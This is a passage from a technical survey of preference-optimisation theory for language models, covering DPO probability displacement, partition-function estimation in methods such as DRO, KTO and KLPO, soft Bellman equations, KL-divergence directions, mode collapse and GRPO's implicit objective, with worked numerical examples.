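A rival account is the squeezing effect, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits to Ren and Sutherland. When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax moves the lost probability mainly to the token that is already most probable. For example, four tokens might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 on their scores to push down the last token raises each of the other scores in proportion to its token's probability. The new probabilities are 0.683,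 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002. The most probable token gains and the other three lose, even though the last token started with a probability of only 0.01.

Squeezing alone cannot explain the single-token results. When responses are one token long, DPO pushes the preferred token's score up by the same amount as it pushes the rejected token's score down, and the effects on all other scores cancel. If each token's score could be adjusted freely, the preferred token would always gain probability. Squeezing matters more in long responses. After the first token where the two responses differ, the rejected response's tokens follow text that doesn't appear in the preferred response, so no upward push matches the downward push on them.

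*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that the fall is inevitable. If the preferred responses were samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio would be −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. This condition roughly holds when developers first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses. But the argument does not explain why probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. The fall is also avoidable, since the preferred responses gained probability in the low-scoring subsets of Razin and colleagues.

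The choice of penalty also affects displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance between distributions. One resulting loss, SquaredPO, produced consistently less displacement than DPO in two settings, and the gap widened as training continued. On MT-Bench, it did slightly better in coding, worse in science and engineering, and about the same elsewhere.

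These accounts are mostly compatible. The DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall because the loss depends only on the ratio within each pair, while the token vectors and the softmax influence which other responses gain probability. The embedding account has the best direct evidence, since its score, computed before training, predicted the size of the fall, and filtering the data by that score restored the refusals.

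### Keeping probability on the responses in the data

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) attributes displacement to a lack of normalisation. In its example, a reference model gives three responses likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. DPO training on the first two lowers both of their likelihoods and leaves the third, C, at 0.3. The paper takes the partition function to be the sum of the likelihoods, so it falls below 1, and dividing by it raises C's probability.

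This cannot happen in a language model, because its probabilities always sum to 1. If A and B both lose probability, C gains it at the same time. The picture can even show the preferred response, B, falling when its probability has risen. Suppose the likelihoods of A and B fell to 0.1 and 0.2, with C at 0.3. Dividing by the total of 0.6 gives probabilities of 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, so B would have risen from 0.3 to 0.333.

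Their remedy does not depend on the illustration. They add a penalty to the loss that discourages changes in the total probability of the two responses:

λ { log( [ π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x) ] / [ π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x) ] ) }²,

where λ sets its strength and π̄ is the length-normalised probability, π^(1/n) for a response of n tokens. They also use length-normalised probabilities in the DPO part of the loss and call the combination N-DPO. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent, and the average change on seven common-sense and reasoning benchmarks in percentage points.

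| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO improved on DPO in every column. The abstract reports a gain of over 20 per cent in Llama's win rate, but the results support 15 per cent. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2 to 8.7 per cent but lowered its benchmark score by a further four points. It also slightly lowered the other two models' win rates.

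Length normalisation also changes what the penalty preserves. Suppose two 100-token responses each have a length-normalised probability of 0.5. If training moves the preferred one to 0.55 and the rejected one to 0.45, their sum stays at 1 and the penalty is zero. But the preferred response has become nearly 14,000 times as probable, and the rejected one nearly 38,000 times less probable. The penalty therefore limits the typical change per token rather than the change in the pair's total probability.

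This fits their finding that, with DPO on the Llama model, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability, but the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less probable. A few such outliers cause much of the displacement, which may be why DPO can improve a model's writing while the preferred responses become less probable. The penalty's gradient is largest for the least probable tokens, so the penalty mainly corrects these outliers.

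Holding the total probability of A and B fixed is a cautious rule when the data contain no information about the remaining response. In the three-response example, this rule keeps C at 0.200. The resulting policy is better than the reference model but still far from the target, which would more than double C's share.

An imitation term keeps only the preferred response's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined such a term with length-normalised DPO and found that the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed within 0.1 of zero while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. Most of the probability taken from the rejected responses must therefore have gone to texts outside the pairs. Im and colleagues found that DPO with an imitation term had a lower win rate than plain DPO on all three models they tested, and that its win rate on Llama was only 4.1 per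 cent.

### Adding more negatives

Hong and colleagues proposed replacing the Bradley–Terry model instead. They model the chance that people prefer a response to every other possible response at once:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)), summed over all y′.

This is an energy-based model whose partition function includes the responses missing from the data. Hong and colleagues substituted DPO's implicit reward for r and proved that the likelihood then has a single maximum, at the target distribution. The proof assumes that only finitely many responses could be anyone's first choice, and that all other texts have a reward of minus infinity. The likelihood also depends on data that nobody can collect, because it would require comparing a response with every possible text.

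The practical loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), approximates the sum with a few negatives. For each prompt, the denominator contains the preferred response, the rejected one and some responses to other prompts in the batch. These mismatched responses require no extra data collection, and lowering their probability keeps the policy from moving probability to irrelevant text. Without them, EPA reduces to DPO.

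Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Method | Rejected responses | Mismatched responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 17.4 | 7.55 |
| Mismatched responses only | 0 | 2 | 9.4 | 6.57 |
| EPA | 1 | 2 | 19.2 | 7.71 |
| InfoNCA | 3 | 0 | 17.3 | 7.50 |
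| EPA | 3 | 2 | 22.0 | 7.58 |
| EPA | 3 | 8 | 24.5 | 7.19 |

Adding more mismatched responses did not help consistently. With three rejected responses, going from two mismatched responses to eight raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered the MT-Bench score. With one rejected response, going from one to six lowered the AlpacaEval score from 21.1 to 16.6. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose the best of three checkpoints for each method, so small differences in MT-Bench scores are hard to interpret. A simpler change to DPO is to add a fixed margin by which the preferred response must outscore the rejected one. With ordinary pairs, this version of DPO scored 22.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, and EPA with the same margin scored 23.0.

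The uniqueness theorem assumes the full sum, so it does not apply to EPA with only a few negatives. Using random responses to other prompts as negatives penalizes the model for putting probability on irrelevant text. But these negatives rarely include a fluent, harmful answer to the current prompt, which is the kind of response that gained probability in the refusal experiment.

### Learning the value of Z(x) from single responses

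Users often rate one response with a thumbs up or down and never see an alternative. With a single response, the equation for the target still contains Z(x):

r(x,y) − V(x) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where V(x) = β log Z(x).

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) turned this equation into a loss called direct reward optimisation (DRO). A second network estimates V(x), and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Normalisation determines the right value of V(x), even though the loss does not include the formula for Z(x). If the difference is zero for every response, then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − V(x))/β ), and these probabilities sum to 1 only if V(x) = β log Z(x). Richemond and colleagues proved that the target policy and this V(x) are the only optimum.

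The proof requires data that cover every response the reference model can produce. With data on A and B alone, the earlier ambiguity returns. The policy that gives C a probability of 0.737 has zero loss at V = 1.609, and so does the policy that gives C 0.079 at V = 0.357. If we knew that V is 1.027, the equation would give A and B probabilities of 0.179 and 0.292, leaving 0.529 for C. The correct Z(x) contains enough information about C to find the target without observing C's reward.

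Ordinary reinforcement learning can subtract any constant from the rewards for a prompt without biasing the gradient, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∂log π(y|x)/∂θ over its own samples is therefore zero. In DRO the responses come from a fixed dataset, so this average is generally not zero and an error in V(x) biases the policy. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the log-probabilities in proportion to 1/β, so the same error in V(x) can distort them ten times as much at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. DRO outperformed KTO in their experiments, which used models of up to 3 billion parameters from T5, an older Google family.

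KTO subtracts a different quantity. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the log-ratio of each response with a reference point,

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Training raises good responses above this average and pushes bad ones below it. At the target, each log-ratio is (r − β log Z)/β, and so is their average with the mean reward in place of r. The difference is (r − mean reward under the target)/β, without Z(x). In the three-response example, z₀ is 0.323, and subtracting it from the log-ratios gives −1.350, −0.350 and 0.650. These are the rewards minus their mean of 1.350.

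Sampling from the policy during training takes too long, so KTO estimates the reference point from a small batch. It pairs each prompt with another prompt's response, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. All the examples in the batch share this estimate, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge is biased. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes a constant Z(x) across the batch. Their objection applies to the shared estimate, because the exact reference point would differ between prompts.

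Removing KTO's reference point lowered a Mistral-based model's score on grade-school math problems from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49.0. DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1, so KTO kept most of its lead in math without the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the reference point to zero when the model has already been trained to imitate the same good responses.

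### Estimates from the mean reward

When a model can generate several responses to each prompt, their mean reward is a simple approximation of β log Z(x). Moonshot AI used this approximation to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The two quantities are nearly equal when β is very large, but the difference between them grows as β falls, as the three-response example shows.

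| β | Mean reward under the reference model | β log Z | Difference | Difference divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.027 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 1.306 | 0.606 | 1.213 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 1.839 | 1.139 | 11.391 |

The mean weights each response by how often the reference model produces it, while β log Z moves towards the highest reward as β falls. If the mean replaces V(x) in the equation for the target, the probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1.39 at β = 1 and to about 88,000 at β = 0.1. No policy can satisfy that equation, so training on a fixed set of responses would lead to a compromise that differs from the target. The error is smaller when the reference model is a recent copy of the policy and each round of training changes the policy only slightly.

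*FlowRL* (2025) instead trains a network to predict Z(x) for each prompt. It uses the trajectory balance loss from generative flow networks, which are models trained to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. With w(x,y) for the unnormalised weight of a response under the target, the basic form of the loss is

( log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log w(x,y) )².

If w(x,y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), this is DRO's squared error divided by β². *FlowRL* aims to cover many good lines of reasoning instead of concentrating on one. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that this method has problems in large-scale training and attributes them to the learned Z(x), which acts mostly as noise for much of the run. *GFlowRL* removes the network that learns Z(x), and its gradients are then about as large as those of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each reward with the others in its group.

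Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, whose revised version dates from October, gives an exact expression for what the mean leaves out. Average both sides of the equation for the target over responses from the reference model. The right-hand side becomes −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_target), and therefore

β log Z(x) = (mean reward under the reference model) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_target).

The last column of the table is this KL divergence. The target is unknown during training, so Zhang's method, KLPO, uses the current policy instead. The resulting constant also minimises the average squared error for the current policy. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL term is zero and the mean reward is the right constant. In the example, the constant rises from 0.700 to 1.027 as the policy approaches the target at β = 1.

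Zhang designed the method for agents that call external tools and take minutes to finish a task. Many machines run these tasks with slightly outdated copies of the policy. Each run is an episode, and the copy that produced it serves as its reference model. Generating several episodes per prompt is slow, but with only one, we would estimate the constant from the same episode that we compare with it, so the error would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

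KLPO therefore applies the equation to each token. It replaces the reward with the token's advantage, which averages zero under the copy that generated the text, so only the KL term remains. That term compares two next-token distributions, so it can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary. But the product of the token-level solutions generally differs from the target for whole responses. The two match only if the token-level normalisers, accumulated along the text, come to the same total for every response.

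## Can a model that writes token by token reach the energy-based target?

The target distribution assigns probabilities to complete responses, but a language model chooses each token before the rest of the response exists. Zhang's token-by-token method generally misses the target for whole responses, but some next-token model always matches it exactly. This is because the chain rule of probability splits any distribution over complete responses into a series of next-token distributions. Blondel and colleagues worked out which scores that model must give each token and how hard those scores are to compute.

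### Scores that look ahead

Let s be the text so far, including the prompt, let a be the next token, and let s′ be the text with a added. Suppose the reward of a response is a sum of token rewards r(s,a). This costs no generality, because we can always put the entire reward on the last token. To keep the formulas short, take β = 1 and count log π_ref as part of the reward. The network gives every possible next token a score q(s,a), and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

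π(a|s) = exp( q(s,a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s,a)), summed over the vocabulary.

The scores that reproduce the target are

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′),

with V(s′) = 0 once the response is complete. This is the soft Bellman equation, and V is the soft value that Ziebart and colleagues calculated backwards over a road map. To check it, multiply the token probabilities along a response. The exponents add up to Σ [ r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s) ]. Each V(s′) is the V(s) of the following step, so everything cancels except the total reward minus V(x), the soft value of the bare prompt. The probability of the response is therefore exp(total reward)/exp(V(x)), and V(x) is log Z(x).

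For example, suppose the vocabulary has two words, red and blue, and every response is two words long. Starting with red gives a reward of 1, and the second word adds nothing. Starting with blue gives no reward, but following it with red gives a reward of 3.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | exp(total) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 1 | 0 | 2.718 | 0.102 |
| red blue | 1 | 0 | 2.718 | 0.102 |
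| blue red | 0 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.757 |
| blue blue | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.038 |

A model that scored the first word by its immediate reward alone would start with red 73 per cent of the time. The correct score adds the soft value of what follows to that reward. The soft value is log(1 + 1) = 0.693 after red and log(exp(3) + 1) = 3.049 after blue, so the correct scores are 1.693 for red and 3.049 for blue. The softmax then gives blue a probability of 0.795, which matches the table, where the two responses that begin with blue have a total probability of 0.757 + 0.038 = 0.795.

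Converting scores back to rewards only requires subtracting V(s′) from each score. With a vocabulary of N tokens and a response of T tokens, this takes on the order of N × T operations, or 5 million for 50,000 tokens and 100 positions. Converting rewards into scores takes on the order of N^T operations, because the soft value at the first position covers every continuation, which is the same infeasible sum of 10^470 terms as before.

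Training on examples avoids this conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that if the networks can represent any scoring function, the maximum-likelihood loss has the same minimum for a next-token model as for an energy-based model of whole responses. A next-token model that fits its data perfectly therefore contains the soft values. Alignment training can't avoid the conversion this way because it starts from a reward and has no samples from the target.

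Real networks only approximate the correct scores. If no score in any context is off by more than ε, Blondel and colleagues show that

KL(target ‖ policy) ≤ 2Tε.

If each score is off by at most ε, the logarithm of the softmax's sum shifts by at most ε, so each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε, and that of a sequence of T tokens by at most 2Tε. For 100 tokens and errors of 0.01, this bound is 2, which would permit a serious mismatch, but it is far too pessimistic for small errors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded quantities, gives Tε²/2, or 0.005 in the same case. Both bounds depend on the worst error in any context, even one the model rarely encounters.

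To test the equivalence, Blondel and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial data for which they could compute every sum exactly. One setting had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4 (4,096 possible sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8 (65,536). The energy-based network took whole sequences as input, while the next-token network took only the preceding tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss, with similar loss curves. The next-token scores also approached the energy-based ones, but only after conversion by the soft Bellman equation. When the data was concentrated almost entirely on one sequence, the distributions still matched but the scores did not, because many different scores produce nearly the same probabilities in that case.

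These tests confirm the algebra, but they provide little evidence about whether a large network can learn to look ahead in real text. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence ignores errors of optimisation and approximation, and that a next-token network must both judge the next token and summarise the value of every possible future from the preceding text alone. For instance, a model that must begin its answer with yes or no has to work out whether 7,919 is prime before it writes its first token. Writing out its reasoning first would spread that work over many tokens, and Blondel and colleagues name the effect of such thinking traces as an open question. They consider the objective sound but its minimum difficult to reach, whereas other researchers had argued that next-token training is inherently short-sighted.

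### Reading rewards off individual tokens

Dai, Xie and Hovy derived the soft Bellman equation for text before Blondel and colleagues, in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018). They started from a method that trains translation models towards a distribution proportional to the exponential of a whole-sentence score, and proved that next-token targets reproduce this distribution only if their scores satisfy the equation. They also made the look-ahead easier to learn by letting the network that estimates it see the correct translation, which the translation model cannot see. Blondel and colleagues do not cite this paper, though they say that their mapping is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. Their main additions are the error bound and the result about maximum likelihood.

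Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, applied the recursion to DPO. The original derivation treats a complete response as a single action, although the model produces it one token at a time. With β and the reference model written out, the soft Bellman equation becomes

β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Summing this per-token term over a response gives the total reward minus V(x), where V(x) is now β log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so it cancels when they are compared, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The implicit reward is therefore a sum of per-token terms, each measuring how much its token improved on the value expected before it.

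Suppose the reference model in the red and blue example gives each word a probability of one half, which leaves the target unchanged. In the response "blue red", the log-ratio is log(0.795/0.5) = 0.464 for blue and log(0.953/0.5) = 0.645 for red. Blue earns nothing itself, but its log-ratio is positive because it makes the later 3 possible. Red earns the full 3, but its log-ratio is only 0.645 because red was already the likely continuation after blue.

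The immediate rewards are less certain than these scores. If we moved every response's total reward to its last token, the target and the log-ratios would stay the same. We can therefore use a DPO-trained model to tell which tokens raised the expected outcome, but not when the reward arrived. Rafailov and colleagues also conclude that every language model's scores are optimal for some token reward, though that reward need not be sensible. They report that beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses and extends each one, improved the output of a DPO-trained model.

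A similar argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses by maximum likelihood. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that this training is a special case of token-level inverse reinforcement learning. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the expert's total reward minus log Z(x). If each token reward is written as q(s,a) − V(s′), the soft values cancel as before, leaving Σ [ q(s,a) − V(s) ], the log-likelihood of the expert's tokens. The result requires that later rewards are not discounted and that the reward function has no additional penalty.

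The equivalence does not change fine-tuning, but it suggests a way to get a reward for each token from the finished model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them directly would favour short responses. Li and colleagues instead subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning. When they changed a correct factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked solution to an overtime problem, the reward fell at the wrong digit and most other tokens kept similar rewards. They then used this reward for reinforcement learning on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts. The resulting models consistently beat fine-tuning alone on instruction-following benchmarks. Their theorem that the reward is at least as reliable as the policy has a gap, because it assumes a strongly curved penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with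 fine-tuning assumes no such penalty.

### When the network cannot express the reward

All these results assume that the scores can vary freely. In a real network, every weight affects many responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, under this constraint, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. These frequencies do not matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which reward DPO finds.

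Their example has three responses, F, G and H, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, the policy equals the reference model. Raising G's probability requires a negative θ. But suppose nearly all the comparisons are between F and H. People usually prefer F, and raising F's probability relative to H's requires a positive θ, which lowers the probability of G, the best response. The table shows the outcome at β = 1.

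| Policy | F | G | H | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs F and H | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs F and G | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO ends with a lower average reward than the reference model it started from, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward cannot end below the reference model's average reward. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must also earn at least as much reward.

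Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty confines these numbers to the part of the reward that has no effect on the best policy the network can represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO.

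These gains do not prove that misspecification limited DPO. Unlike a policy with one parameter, a network with billions of weights can usually fit tens of thousands of pairs, and an extra number for each response may also help by absorbing labelling errors. The example does prove that when the network cannot express the true reward, DPO may not be equivalent to reinforcement learning even if the data cover every response.

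### The two directions of KL divergence

For a policy π and a target p, machine-learning researchers usually call KL(π ‖ p) the reverse KL divergence and KL(p ‖ π) the forward one. The reverse form averages over the policy's own samples. It heavily penalises the policy for producing responses that are rare under the target, but a peak that the policy never samples adds nothing to the average. It is usually called "mode seeking". The forward form, usually called "mass covering", averages over the target's samples, so it heavily penalises a policy that misses a peak. The standard illustration of the difference fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks.

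GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this contrast between the two directions of KL divergence arises because a single bell curve cannot match the target. In their simulations, a policy flexible enough to match a two-peaked target reached it under either direction. Language models lie somewhere between these cases, so it is premature to blame the reverse KL for every loss of variety.

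The direction matters in another way when it appears in the penalty. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), leads to the exponential target. Swapping the arguments to KL(π_ref ‖ π) leads to a different optimum,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that training with this penalty does not amount to minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the "mass covering" intuition need not carry over.

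### Nine to one stays nine to one

Divide the target probability of one response by that of another, and the partition function cancels:

log( π_target(y₁) / π_target(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and their relative odds match the reference model's at every β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 9 per cent of the time, another 1 per cent, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1, the target gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 90 and 10 per cent. A smaller β makes wrong answers even less likely, but the first correct answer remains nine times as likely as the second.

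When rewards differ, a small β has the opposite problem, because it greatly magnifies small differences. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 10^43. Between these extremes, β determines whether the optimal policy favors a common answer or a better one. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one was about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and the optimal policy did switch to favoring the better answer as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

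They then rewarded a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for answering either 1 or 2. Over a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured.

The formula only partly explains this. A target that keeps the original odds still includes the rarer answer, so runs that dropped it moved past the optimum of their objective, and any run that settled on 2 ended on the answer the target makes less likely. The objective does little to prevent either outcome. With odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.001, abandoning the rarer answer lowers the objective by only 0.0001, so chance in the sampling can easily outweigh the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only opposes.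 Its remedy divides each reward by the policy's probability of the outcome, much as the distributional policy gradient divides the target's weight by that probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability at the optimum. That is correct, but the probability can be as small as 10^−43. Korbak and colleagues recommended the penalty to prevent collapse onto a single best response, and in principle it does so when responses tie. Whether keeping odds of 9 to 1 between two correct answers is a fault depends on the purpose. It is exactly right as a Bayesian update, since learning that both answers are correct gives no reason to change their odds. For a system that searches for new drugs or proofs, it means that training never favours an unusual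 solution over an equally good familiar one.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good response z that is most likely under the reference model and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

The bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability. With odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.01, the rarer answer gets a reward of 1.022 instead of 1, and the target gives both answers the same probability. With this bonus, many runs on the two-answer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It produced slightly more distinct kinds of answer, but its responses were no more varied in meaning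 by an embedding-based measure. Equal probability is a questionable aim for long texts. Among good responses, it removes the higher probability that the reference model gives to normal writing, and if only the final answer is checked, a clear proof and a garbled one count as equally good.

### Which methods aim at this target?

Tan and Hong present the exponential form as the common optimum of KL-regularised training, including GRPO. This holds for the objective as usually written, but Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that GRPO as originally published has a different one. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Its penalty for a response is

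ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x).

Averaged over the policy's samples, this equals KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended. But training differentiates the penalty with the samples held fixed. The derivative of −log ρ then averages to zero, and the derivative of ρ gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the other direction. (Vojnovic and Yun call this one "reverse", contrary to GX-Chen and colleagues, because they take the usual penalty as their starting point.)

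Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second departure. In large groups, it has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards, so the penalty weakens as the policy becomes more certain. For responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optima are as follows.

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, exponential target | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
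| Penalty with its arguments swapped | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| GRPO with large groups | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.642 |

The gap can be wider when there is one right and one wrong answer. If the reference model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time and β = 1, its probability is 23 per cent under the exponential target, 32 per cent under GRPO with groups of two, and 59 per cent under GRPO with large groups. At β = 0.04, a default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a popular library, the exponential target and GRPO's optimum both put nearly all the probability on the right answer, so the difference matters little for right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO's optimum, like the exponential target, also keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers.

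GRPO regains the exponential target if it weights the penalty so that its gradient has the intended direction and subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The analysis leaves out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. It also describes where training would settle, but does not guarantee that training gets there. For example, a correct answer that is never sampled in a group contributes nothing to the update, however probable it is at the optimum.

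Tan and Hong then assume that the trained model is exactly at the exponential optimum, and apply this to a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They also assume that the reward for moving from draft f to draft g is the improvement in some quality score, h(g) − h(f), and that the pretrained model moves between drafts reversibly, so that g follows f as often as f follows g in its data. From this they derive an energy for each draft that determines the ratio of forward to backward moves, and show that the distribution of drafts never gets further from a stationary distribution that favours low energies. But any process with fixed transition probabilities and a stationary distribution has that last property. Reversibility is also doubtful for revision, since people write corrections after mistakes far more often than mistakes after corrections.

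Their account of training with verifiable rewards assumes that the policy moves along a one-parameter path. Along the natural path of this kind, the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward, only the share of correct answers changes. The remaining distance to the target then depends on two accuracies, the current a and the target's a*:

KL(π ‖ π_target) = a log(a/a*) + (1 − a) log( (1 − a)/(1 − a*) ).

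On this path, the odds between two correct answers stay the same throughout training. The Qwen runs that dropped one of their two correct answers had left this path, so accuracy alone could not have measured their distance from the target.

### Outcomes the model does not control

Like the trajectory form of inverse reinforcement learning, the exact equivalence between next-token and energy-based models holds while a model writes on its own, but not once it calls a search engine or runs a program. Blondel and colleagues give the general soft Bellman equation, which averages V over the possible next texts, but their equivalence covers only the case where the next text is predictable. If developers define the target by reweighting whole transcripts, including tool results, the target is optimistic about luck, as in the earlier gamble, and a small β makes this worse.

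Suppose an agent can either answer directly for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or call a tool that works one time in ten, with a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β = 0.1. Reweighting transcripts gives the tool call a value of 0.1 × log(0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9) = 0.77, although its average reward is 0.1, so the agent would call the tool 94 per cent of the time. Averaging over the tool's results first, as causal entropy requires, lowers that rate to 2 per cent.

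Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the agent's own tokens averages over the tool results, so its optimum avoids the error. Methods that fit fixed transcripts are more prone to it. In the token-level derivation of DPO, the soft values cancel only if the model could have predicted the value after each step. When a search happens to return the right page, the value rises by more than it would on average, and the difference stays in the sum. The DPO loss has no term for this difference, so it attributes the effect of a lucky result to the tokens the agent wrote.

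## What does the reference model do, and can it be changed or dropped?

The reference model usually has three roles. It is the base measure of the target distribution, the factor that exp(r/β) multiplies. In the standard theory, it also generates the responses that people compare. Finally, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it, which limits the harm from errors in a learned reward. The policy is normally initialized from the reference model as well.

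In older energy-based work, researchers chose the base model, the noise or sampling distribution, and the penalty against reward errors separately. Rosenfeld's sentence models had a base model p_0, but researchers who used noise contrastive estimation picked the noise for how well it trained the classifier. In guided cost learning, the sampler could be any distribution that covered the important trajectories, because importance weights corrected for the mismatch. To guard against errors in the reward, researchers could penalise the reward function itself, as Ho and Ermon did.

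Developers can also separate the reference model's roles when aligning language models. When they train with DPO on UltraFeedback, other models have already written the responses, so changing the reference model in the loss changes the target and the restraint on the trained model, but not the data.

### How much the base measure counts

Two responses are equally probable under the target when the difference in their rewards offsets the difference in their reference probabilities. If y₂ is the rarer one under the reference model, it needs an extra reward of

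β log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

If y₁ has a reference probability near one and y₂ has one in a million, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 13.8, so y₂ needs a reward 13.8β higher than y₁'s to become equally likely. That difference is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.138 at β = 0.01.

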